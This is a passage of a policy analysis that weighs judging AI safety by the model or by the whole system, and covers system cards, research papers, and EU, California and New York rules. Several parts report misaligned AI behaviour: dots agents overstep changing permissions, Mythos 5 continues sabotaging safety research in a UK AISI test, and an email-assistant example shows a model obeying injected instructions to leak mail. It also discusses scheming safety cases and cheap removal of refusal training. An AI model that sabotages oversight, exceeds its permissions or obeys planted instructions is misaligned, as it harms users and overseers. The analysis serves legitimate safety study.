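On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers and can handle a person's email, calendar and other recurring work. Although dots use the same GPT-6 Astra model as other products, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra system card with new tests of dots.

Some of these tests compare dots with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On a difficult set of workplace tasks, Astra's rate of severe misbehavior was similarly low in both products (0.84% in dots). But the products used different confirmation policies, and dots gave its policy a higher priority among the model's instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the harness.

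Because dots keep reading new messages, OpenAI also tested whether repeated malicious emails would eventually weaken their resistance to attacks. In each of 100 runs, an agent received 500 emails, 166 of which contained attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In early trials, however, human testers found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for approval. OpenAI fixed these by revising the confirmation policy, much as Anthropic had revised its claude.ai prompt.

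Other tests revealed overreach that a single short task would have missed. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which what they were allowed to do kept changing, often without an explicit announcement. Testers flagged moderate overreach in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. Typical examples were carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document. There were no severe breaches. OpenAI notes that the same thing can happen in long Codex sessions.

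OpenAI carried over Astra's ratings for dangerous abilities without reporting new capability tests. It did check that its safeguards against misuse still worked, and found that they blocked 87.5% of high-risk hacking activity in dots and 85% in Codex.

Not every product gets this treatment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

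Google DeepMind's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro is only a few pages long, and a separate report covers dangerous abilities. The card gives most safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers can tell whether the new model improved but not how often it still fails. Google says it may update its cards when it revises a model.

xAI has published much less. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and did not publish a card for it until the following month. Grok 4.6, from August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation, according to Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, a comparison of system cards for the newsletter Free Systems.

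### Records of later changes

A system card describes a product at launch, and developers differ in how they record later changes. The changelog in Anthropic's June card has one entry, dated 11 June, which covers corrections and the replacement of the hidden safeguard on AI development. It doesn't include the August update to the biology classifier, even though that update changed which model answered many questions.

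The assessed risk can also change while the product stays the same. In June, Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions by its models as very low. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent reports of how models had behaved during hacking tests. This new information, rather than a change in weights or safeguards, led to the higher rating, and Anthropic had already discussed it in an August Risk Report. Since Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's models, the higher rating presumably applies to Mythos 5 too, but the Mythos 5 card still gives the old rating.

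OpenAI records more changes but spreads them across more places. The Astra card's changelog has six entries for September alone. On 22 September, OpenAI replaced Astra's health benchmark scores because it had set up the original tests incorrectly. The same day, it added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a page that lists the company's safety publications, includes two later updates for Luna, one from October that also covers Sol and one dated 29 October for Luna alone. The full record for Luna therefore spans at least three documents, the first of which is an appendix to a different model's card. GPT-6.1 Terra also appears in an addendum to Astra's card.

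This approach preserves a dated description of each version, and an update can add tests that the original card lacked. When OpenAI revised GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it included dedicated tests for users under 18 for the first time. But changes to safeguards are harder to trace. OpenAI described GPT-5.2's safety measures as "largely the same" as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. Readers can look up the earlier measures, but they can't tell from that phrase what changed.

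Safeguards rarely have their own documents. One exception on the OpenAI list is a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse.

### Independent reviews

Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards, along with supporting material, totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, but their length did not make the models easier to compare. Some cards are mainly about capabilities, while others give more space to safety or to the decision to release. Even when two developers report the same benchmark, they may have used different harnesses, levels of reasoning effort or selections of tasks.

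The comparison also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as one entry. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index that grew out of the project, covers 28 cards from nine developers. It lists Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 separately, though they share weights and a system card. For the previous generation, it lists Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, although most of the safety results in that generation's card came from Mythos.

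*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines the June card in more detail and compares it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depend on internal testing software, large computing budgets or configurations that the public API does not offer. When Simula published its analysis, outsiders could not test either product at all, because an American export-control order had led Anthropic to shut both down worldwide. Simula found similar limits in OpenAI's and Google's cards, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about comparisons with rival models and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

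Simula also accuses Anthropic of placing bad news beneath reassuring headlines. The web browsing results support this, since the card's opening summary omits them and calls Mythos 5 "broadly comparable" to earlier models on agent safety. The charge is less fair for self-harm, because the same summary reports that the model got worse.

Simula's own summary reports that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research, but it omits an important test condition. The figure comes from a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the model a record of work that it had supposedly already begun to sabotage. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview. Without such a record, Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research. The institute considers the increase noteworthy but warns that models may never encounter such a record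 in real use.

Two wider surveys suggest that documentation is thinner elsewhere. The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers changed their criteria between those years. The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 agents and found that only four had their own system card. Most of the 30 run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a customer can often read hundreds of pages about an agent's underlying model but find no safety results for the agent itself.

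## Should safety be judged for the model or for the whole system?

Whether to judge the model or the whole system depends on the risk. Testing the weights can show what a thief would gain by stealing them, but not how often an email assistant built on them will leak its owner's mail. Assessing many risks requires evidence about both the model and the system, and that evidence is often split between the developer and the company deploying the model.

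### What a model cannot know about its use

The best-known argument for judging the whole system comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a harmful web page. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click, but nothing in the text is malicious. The harm comes from the web page, which the model has no access to, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails at all.

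Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disinformation and biological weapons. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped one.

Later events partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Fable 5's original biology classifier caused the kind of overbroad refusals they predicted, but the August update was much narrower, so there is a middle ground. The size of that middle ground depends on how well the content of a request predicts its purpose. An email's content predicts very little about its purpose. For a few kinds of content, the purpose doesn't matter, and they accept child sexual abuse material and memorized copyrighted text as exceptions to their rule.

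One of their premises is out of date. In 2024 they played down the danger of models giving information to bioterrorists, because the information was already online and the hard part was the laboratory work. Anthropic now says Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

Judging the whole system instead of the model does not automatically supply the missing context. A classifier that reads the same request for an email has no more information about the link than the model does, but an email scanner can check the link. A provider that reviews an account can also consider hundreds of requests together, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is much easier than judging each request as it arrives.

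*AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is mainly about where to put defenses, and it still supports adversarial testing of models as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. Deciding where defenses belong does not settle which unit an assessment should cover, because a danger can come from the weights even when the best defense against it is somewhere else.

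### Safety as a property of the whole

Safety engineers make a broader claim that covers accidents as well as misuse. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, distinguishes reliability from safety in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). An engineer can test a valve on its own to find out how often it meets its specification, but can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what plant it is in and how it relates to the other parts. A gun fired in an empty desert may be both safe and reliable, but the same gun fired in a crowded mall is no longer safe, even though it is just as reliable.

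On this view, accidents often come from the way parts interact. The software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander mistook sensor noise for touchdown and shut down the descent engines too early. Leveson attributes such losses to missing constraints on how parts interact, in this case a constraint that would have kept the engines on until the craft had landed.

Leveson's gun example also supports assessing the model on its own. A gun's power is a property of the gun, and a government deciding who may own one needs to know how powerful the gun is. A model's ability to write exploits is more like the gun's power than like its safety, and testers can measure it without knowing who will use the model.

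In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's approach to software that predicts crime. Engineers can adjust such a model until its outputs satisfy a fairness measure. But if the police still make more arrests in neighborhoods they already patrol heavily, those arrests become training data for the next version, and the bias returns. Testing the model on a single day can't detect this loop.

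It is hard to decide where a crime prediction system ends, since the courts and the housing market also affect who gets arrested. Dobbe includes the conditions that are related to accidents and that the designers have some control over. For crime prediction, these are the source of the data and the way the police use the results.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide safety evaluation into three layers. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often the AI produces false statements. A human interaction study examines whether people believe those statements, which may depend on how the product labels its content. A systemic impact study examines whether they damage public knowledge. Weidinger and colleagues use "AI system" to mean a trained model, possibly with filters, that is ready to go into a product. Their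 capability layer can therefore include safeguards that a test of the weights would leave out, but they still consider it insufficient for assessing safety on its own.

An experiment on advice shows that the safety of an answer depends heavily on who receives it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of fictional users with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another AI model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with and without a profile. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users.

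The gap remained even when the question included up to five facts about the user. Its size is uncertain because the AI's ratings were not formally checked against those of human experts, but the ratings dropped for all three models and both subjects. The answers were identical, so neither the model nor the rest of the system can explain the difference. An assessment of advice therefore has to specify the user as well as the product.

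Most published tests don't assess how people use the system. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of fairness, privacy and other ethical principles from 257 computing papers. Of these measures, 57% assessed the model, 43% assessed its output and 25% assessed how users interact with the output, with some measures counted in more than one group. The search ended in early 2024, so it missed most tests of recent agents.

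### What travels with the weights

Theft is the clearest reason to judge the model. A thief who copies the weights doesn't get the classifiers, the account monitoring or the system prompt, and anyone who downloads published weights can run them without such protections. The effects of training a model to refuse are copied with the weights, but further training can undo them.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two open-weight model families. To estimate how dangerous a version is, the researchers multiply its willingness to answer dangerous questions by its ability, which they estimate from harmless questions. In both families, the gap in estimated danger between the two versions is wider for larger models.

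Multiplying willingness by ability helps explain this. Suppose safeguards reduce willingness from 90% to 10%. For a model with an ability of 0.3, removing them raises the product from 0.03 to 0.27, a gap of 0.24. For a model with an ability of 0.6, the product rises from 0.06 to 0.54, a gap of 0.48. The safeguards reduce willingness by the same amount in both cases, but the gap is twice as large for the more capable model. The study covered only two model families and basic safeguards, so its results can't establish how fast the gap grows in current models.

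Narayanan and Kapoor reply that evaluators should measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. In 2024 they reported that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities but a substantial risk of sexual images made without consent. The method is still sound, but the software finding does not apply to a model as good at writing exploits as Mythos 5. A thief would also build a harness, so the most relevant test combines the weights with the best tools a capable thief could give them.

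The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Fable 5 showed that safeguards can fail even if nobody steals the weights. This is a good reason to find out what the weights can do, but the safeguards should still be assessed. An assessment of the weights alone would give Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same rating, and it would give developers no credit for improving a classifier.

Developers also use their models internally, where a product's safeguards may be missing. Google DeepMind addressed one risk of internal use in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. DeepMind argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. To cause such harm, the model would need both basic awareness of its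 own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and tests suggested that it lacked at least one of these.

The conclusion of DeepMind's scheming inability safety case seems to be about the model, but outside reviewers found its scope unclear. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) could not tell whether "AI model" included the harness, memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

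They also disputed the claim that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody was hiding anything. CrowdStrike could change millions of machines through its updates, and the ordinary checks failed. The danger of a model inside Google likewise depends on what it can reach and who checks its work. Internal use is therefore a reason to assess the developer's own system as well as the customer's.

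Scale is another argument for assessing the model. One model can feed thousands of products, and a fault in its weights can reach all of them. Repeating a test of biological knowledge for every product would be wasteful. But evidence about a component may not hold when the component is used in a different system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Boeing, which told regulators that a subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new plane, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues consider model benchmarks necessary but not enough to establish safety. A deployer can reuse a developer's results, but only after checking that the conditions of the test still apply.

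Tendencies such as flattery come largely from training, so they should appear in every product that uses the same weights. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested this with six models and 60,112 scored evaluations. The models answered questions about bias, truthfulness and flattery, along with harmless requests that a model might needlessly refuse. They did so both directly and in three harnesses. One alternates between reasoning and actions, and another has several agents work together. Each lowered the average score by only 0.8 points, which supports judging safety for the model.

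The third harness splits a question into parts for separate workers and combines their answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points. On the flattery test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with this harness than when asked directly, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

Some of this is a measurement effect. When a multiple-choice question was split up, the workers usually didn't see the answer options, and changing the question format alone shifted scores by roughly 5 to 20 points on most tests. But real products also split up tasks, and their developers may not notice what gets lost. Gringras concludes that evaluators need to test each configuration, although the results for the other two harnesses suggest that many configurations will behave similarly on average. The study did not test dangerous actions.

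### Is a model without safeguards the worst case?

Testing a model without safeguards gives an upper bound on the risk of a product that adds only certain filters. This fails for most other components, so a developer cannot rely on one test of the model to bound the risk of every product built on it.

Take a filter that can only block answers. For a given request, let *h* be the expected harm from the model's answer, *c* the probability that the filter blocks it, and *z* the harm from a block. The expected harm with the filter is

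*(1 − c)h + cz*

This is no greater than *h* as long as *z* is no greater than *h*, meaning that blocking an answer does no more harm than giving it. If this is true of every request, the upper bound holds for any mix of requests, so the product's users don't have to resemble the testers.

Suppose 100 people ask for help with hacking and the model gives 30 of them a harmful answer. A filter flags 60 of the requests, including 25 of those 30. If the product refuses all 60, five harmful answers reach users. A worse filter would let more through, but at most 30.

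Suppose the product passes the 60 flagged requests to a substitute model, which answers half of them harmfully. The total is 5 + 30 = 35, which exceeds the supposed upper bound. The substitute helped some people the original model would have refused, as happened in Anthropic's September audit of Fable 5.1. A plain refusal can also break the rule. If someone asks whether a friend who has swallowed too many pills needs an ambulance, blocking the answer could be the most harmful outcome.

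Tools and private data break the upper bound more directly. A model that has no access to anyone's email can't leak it, so a test of the model alone would find no leaks. Now suppose an assistant built on the model can read a user's inbox and send messages. The user gets 100 emails a day, one in 10,000 emails contains hidden instructions to forward private mail, and the assistant follows 3% of such instructions. The expected number of leaks per user per day is

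*100 × 0.0001 × 0.03 = 0.0003*

With 10,000 users, that is three leaks a day. The weights have not changed, but strangers can now give instructions to a model that has private data and can send it out.

Memory and document search both expose a system to unreliable or planted text. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) points out that searching a company's files can give fresher answers but also lets in outdated or planted documents. An answer based on these documents may look more trustworthy because it has citations. A memory could also preserve a planted instruction long after the user has deleted the email that contained it.

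A harness can add capability by letting a model run code, see what failed and try again. It can also make behavior worse without adding any capability. For example, Opus 4.6 did worse on Gringras's flattery questions in the harness that split them up than when it answered them directly, so its direct score was not a worst case.

Developers can get a better upper bound by testing the most capable configuration they can build, with strong tools, no filters and weights that have had little refusal training. Some of Anthropic's biological weapons tests come close to this. Such tests give a reasonable estimate of how much help a malicious user could get, at least until somebody builds better tools or finds a better way to prompt the model. They don't give an upper bound on leaks or unauthorized actions, because those depend on each customer's data and permissions.

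### Which unit fits which risk

The table gives the most suitable unit for five risks and what a narrower or different test would miss.

| Risk | What to assess | What another test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The model, without filters and with strong tools | A product test includes filters that a thief would not have |
| Harmful advice to a distressed user | The product, in long conversations with different kinds of users | A model test leaves out the system prompt and the user's circumstances |
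| Prompt injection through tools | The whole agent, with its real tools and permissions | A model test can't show what a successful attacker could reach |
| Misaligned behavior | The model in many harnesses, then the system in which it will work | One product may never create the situation that reveals the problem |
| Bias | The model for stereotypes, and the whole decision process for unequal treatment | A model test leaves out how people use the result |

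A model test covers only the damage a stolen model could do. The likelihood of theft depends on how well the developer protects its computers, which requires a separate security assessment. Neither the damage nor the likelihood depends much on the chat product.

Whether a model gives harmful advice depends heavily on the product it is used in. For example, the claude.ai system prompt affects how the model responds in conversations about self-harm. A developer should still publish the model's score without a system prompt, because that may be the only score that applies to a small company building its own app.

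Testing a whole agent for prompt injection can show that private data leaked without showing why. Singapore AISI therefore recommends testing components when a system underperforms. Here, testing the model is useful mainly for diagnosing the failure. If the leak occurs when the agent uses a tool, the company needs better safeguards on tools, but if it occurs in the final answer, an output filter may help.

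Misaligned behavior needs to be assessed for both the model and the system, because the harm depends on the model's tendencies and on what the system lets it do. Gringras cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training failed to prevent misalignment when a model moved from chat to working as an agent. A model's good record in one product is therefore weak evidence about its behavior in another. A rare tendency toward misaligned behavior may also be tolerable in a chatbot but not in an agent that can change the software on millions of computers.

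Bias can also arise outside the model. Kroll and colleagues describe an American health-care program that used patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than other patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers were concerned about bias but missed this source. The model could have predicted costs equally well for both groups and passed a fairness test. In a chatbot, by contrast, a stereotype often comes from the weights, and testing the model can reveal it before anyone builds a product.

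### Who can test what

Weidinger and colleagues give the model's developer the main responsibility for testing capabilities. They consider the company that builds the application best placed to study how people use it. That company should also test any technical parts it changes, such as a filter or a model it has trained further. They consider governments and other outside groups best placed to study effects on society. A developer that sells its own app has the responsibilities of both the developer and the application company.

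The email assistant shows why the model's developer and the company deploying the assistant have to share results. The developer can use simulated inboxes to estimate how often the model follows hidden instructions, 3% in the example. The deploying company can estimate how many emails arrive, what they contain and what the assistant may send. Neither can calculate the number of leaks alone. The deploying company's prompt and tools may also change the 3% rate, so it is only a starting point.

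Abbas and colleagues turn such numbers into a decision by multiplying the probability of each type of failure by its cost and adding up the results. They do this only for failures that can reasonably be given a price, such as a mistaken refund. For harms like the exposure of sensitive personal data, they set a maximum probability that applies regardless of savings elsewhere. Both the probabilities and the costs depend on the deployment, so the same model can be acceptable for drafting an explanation of a refund but unacceptable for issuing the refund.

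*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a more difficult example. RobotCorp, a hypothetical company, wants an agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. RobotCorp cannot simply rely on DeepMind's safety case, which assumed that Google's own oversight was in place. The reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean losses of more than $1 billion, far more than most customers could accept. They found unresolved objections to the argument as well.

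RobotCorp therefore has to assess its own configuration, including the model, harness, permissions, monitoring of new code and the robots' ability to withstand bad code. The researchers could not justify deploying the agent as first planned, so they widened the system to include more controls. They also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether RobotCorp should invest in developing those controls and gathering evidence.

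One proposal is for developers to supply a "component safety case" with each model. It would state the conditions under which the safety claims hold, what the customer must do, and how the model is known to fail, and it would include test results for an identified configuration. Suppliers in other industries already do something similar. Under ISO 26262, a standard for car electronics, the maker of a part that could go into many vehicles states its assumptions about how the part will be used, and the carmaker can check whether those assumptions hold.

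A developer could abuse this arrangement by setting conditions so strict that almost any accident becomes the customer's fault. Kroll and colleagues criticize approaches to AI safety that push responsibility onto front-line developers and consumers. Small companies also can't test safeguards at Anthropic's scale. The developer should therefore test the common combinations of tools and permissions, and each customer should test what is unusual about its product.

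Independent testers are still necessary, partly because of developers' incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a developer that builds the strongest attack tools it can may discover a danger it can't prevent, and then has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model people can use for attacks. Outside testers don't have that reason to avoid looking, but they need access to both the model and realistic deployments. Testing an agent like RobotCorp's therefore requires cooperation from two companies.

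## Which unit do laws and company safety frameworks use?

Most current rules regulate the model, and most create a new duty when a company releases a new or more capable one. Under the EU's Code of Practice and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, loosening a classifier or editing a system prompt can also create a duty if the change undermines the earlier argument that the product is safe. In California, whether such a change creates a duty depends largely on a definition each developer writes for itself.

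### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A "general-purpose AI model" can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. An "AI system" is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as text or decisions, that can influence the world around it. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

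The Act does not define "AI model" by itself, so it is uncertain whether some components are part of the model. A user interface clearly is not. A safety classifier probably is not either, since it is a separate network, but a provider may sell access to the model only with the classifier attached.

OpenAI has duties of both kinds. As the provider of a model, it must document how it trained and tested the model and give information about the model to the companies that build on it. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, OpenAI must also test it adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. As the provider of ChatGPT, which is a system, it must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The heaviest duties for systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets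 credit.

The term "substantial modification" comes from the Act's rules for systems. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The rule is the same whether the provider changed the weights, the prompt or a filter.

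Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. If it edits the system prompt so that the tool also recommends which employees to dismiss, the tool's purpose has changed and it needs a new assessment. Telling the tool to give less weight to career gaps might affect its accuracy, so that edit is harder to classify. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would not require a new assessment. The company can also use the first assessment to describe changes it expects to make, much as makers of medical devices can get planned changes approved in advance.

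However, the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU delayed them by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules were due to start in August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, as the trade association Leaseurope explains. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

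Some other rules for systems took effect on 2 December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists two new prohibitions that began that day. The duty to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video also began to apply then to systems that were on the market before August. None of these rules requires a new safety assessment when a provider edits a prompt.

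The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Under the Commission's original proposal, the office would supervise both the model and the system when one company built both. A single regulator could then examine Claude's weights and its classifiers together, although the legal duties for each would remain separate.

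### The one-third test for modified models

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that trains someone else's model further normally becomes a model provider itself if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, that means more than 10^25 operations. If the company can't find out the original figure and the model poses systemic risk, it uses one-third of the Act's 10^25 threshold instead.

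The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. Even then, the company's duties cover only its modification, so it doesn't have to document the original training.

Editing a system prompt cannot meet this test, because it involves no training. Training a new classifier takes computing power but doesn't meet the test either, because it doesn't modify the original model. The test can also miss dangerous changes to the weights. Someone who downloads a model can remove much of its refusal training with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it, and so would normally not become a provider.

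The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the original developer's later changes to a model are always part of that model's lifecycle and never create a new model. The lifecycle begins with the large training run that produces the base network. The May and June versions of GPT-5.5 Instant would therefore be one model if OpenAI built both from the same run, even though their safety scores differ considerably. Two products with different names could also be one model.

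Under this generous definition of a model, the provider must still keep its documentation up to date and manage systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle. A provider that weakened an important safeguard could therefore breach its existing duty to reduce risk without creating a new model.

### Updating a report under the EU's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable.

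METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example company framework based mainly on the Code (METR, 2025). Under this framework, a company analyzes four main kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It then decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

The Model Report covers much of the system as well as the model. A signatory has to describe the versions of the model it offers and how their safeguards differ. It also has to specify how the model should behave, including by providing the system prompt. The Code lists input and output filters among the possible safety measures, so a classifier can be part of the reason a risk is acceptable.

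A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this reasoning no longer holds. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or which systems it is part of
- serious incidents or near misses
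- new evidence that the earlier tests were inaccurate

If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the signatory must finish the new risk assessment before the change reaches the market. The updated report needs a version number, a date and a changelog. A signatory must also send an updated report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed.

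Editing a system prompt or classifier is therefore a material change if it undermines the safety argument. Adding the medicine rule to the prompt of Claude Opus 5 would not require an update, because a wrong dose of ibuprofen is not a systemic risk. Removing the classifier that stops help with biological weapons almost certainly would require one. The company has to judge whether changes between these extremes are material.

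The rule on timing is less clear. The Code requires an update in advance for a deliberate change "to a model", and a provider could argue that its classifier is a separate component. On that reading, the provider could release a weaker classifier first and update the report within a reasonable time afterwards. This would defeat much of the rule's purpose, since the Code treats filters as part of the case for releasing a model, so the AI Office would have good grounds to reject that reading.

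### Substantially modified models in California

California's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It regulates "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The main duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

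SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. SB 53 therefore wouldn't cover the risk that a chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose of medicine for a child.

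A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one it has already released. A large developer must also summarize in the report its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", and it confusingly defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The OECD and the EU define an AI *system* in almost the same way. If the legislature meant a whole system, a product's classifiers could be part of the model, and loosening one could count as modifying the model.

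Other parts of the law suggest a narrower meaning. A frontier model is something a developer trains, and developers don't train system prompts. "Deploy" includes making a model available for "combination with other software", which implies that the other software is not part of the model. The rules for counting computing power list fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" together, so "modifications" probably means changes to the weights. The narrower reading is more convincing, but a court could reasonably apply the definition literally.

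An earlier California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, is much clearer. It covers generative AI systems and services, and it defines a substantial modification to include any update that materially changes functionality or performance. A new classifier could meet that definition. California therefore uses similar phrases for two different units, though the earlier law would require information about data, not a safety assessment.

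SB 53 lets each large developer decide when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report, but the developer's framework must describe how it makes that decision. One company could count changes to safeguards, while another could count only changes to weights. Large developers must follow their own published frameworks, so a stricter definition would legally bind the company that chose it.

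Anthropic's legal document for this purpose is its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic distinguishes it from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and can go beyond the law. Anthropic has also proposed a federal law under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified". Unless the law defined that phrase, it would have the same gap as California's.

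OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves both California and the EU, and uses the word "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. Combining them could have the unexpected benefit of making the Code's rule on updates enforceable. The Code is voluntary, but if a company puts that rule into a framework that also serves SB 53, California can penalize the company for breaking it.

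SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Suppose a company reports a high success rate for a classifier in its system card, then later loosens the classifier. The company could break the law by repeating the old figure as a description of the current product, unless it did so in good faith and had reasonable grounds. It is less clear whether the company can leave the old card online, since the statement was true when the company made it.

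### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a model and a frontier model the same way SB 53 does. It also has the same trigger for a new report and, like SB 53, doesn't define "substantially modified". A company that only builds an app on someone else's frontier model has no duties under the act, because a "frontier developer" must have trained such a model. That company could remove every instruction and filter it had added without having to file a report with New York.

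New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require faster disclosure if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include physical harm caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A classifier change is not itself an incident, but it could lead to one.

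The more important difference for versioning is that New York's regulator can write further rules. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can require additional reports or publications to improve safety and transparency, and it could use this power to clarify when a changed safeguard needs a new report, without an amendment to the law. Penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones would give a large developer some reason to comply, although these sums are small for the companies concerned.

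### The White House Accord and its deadlines

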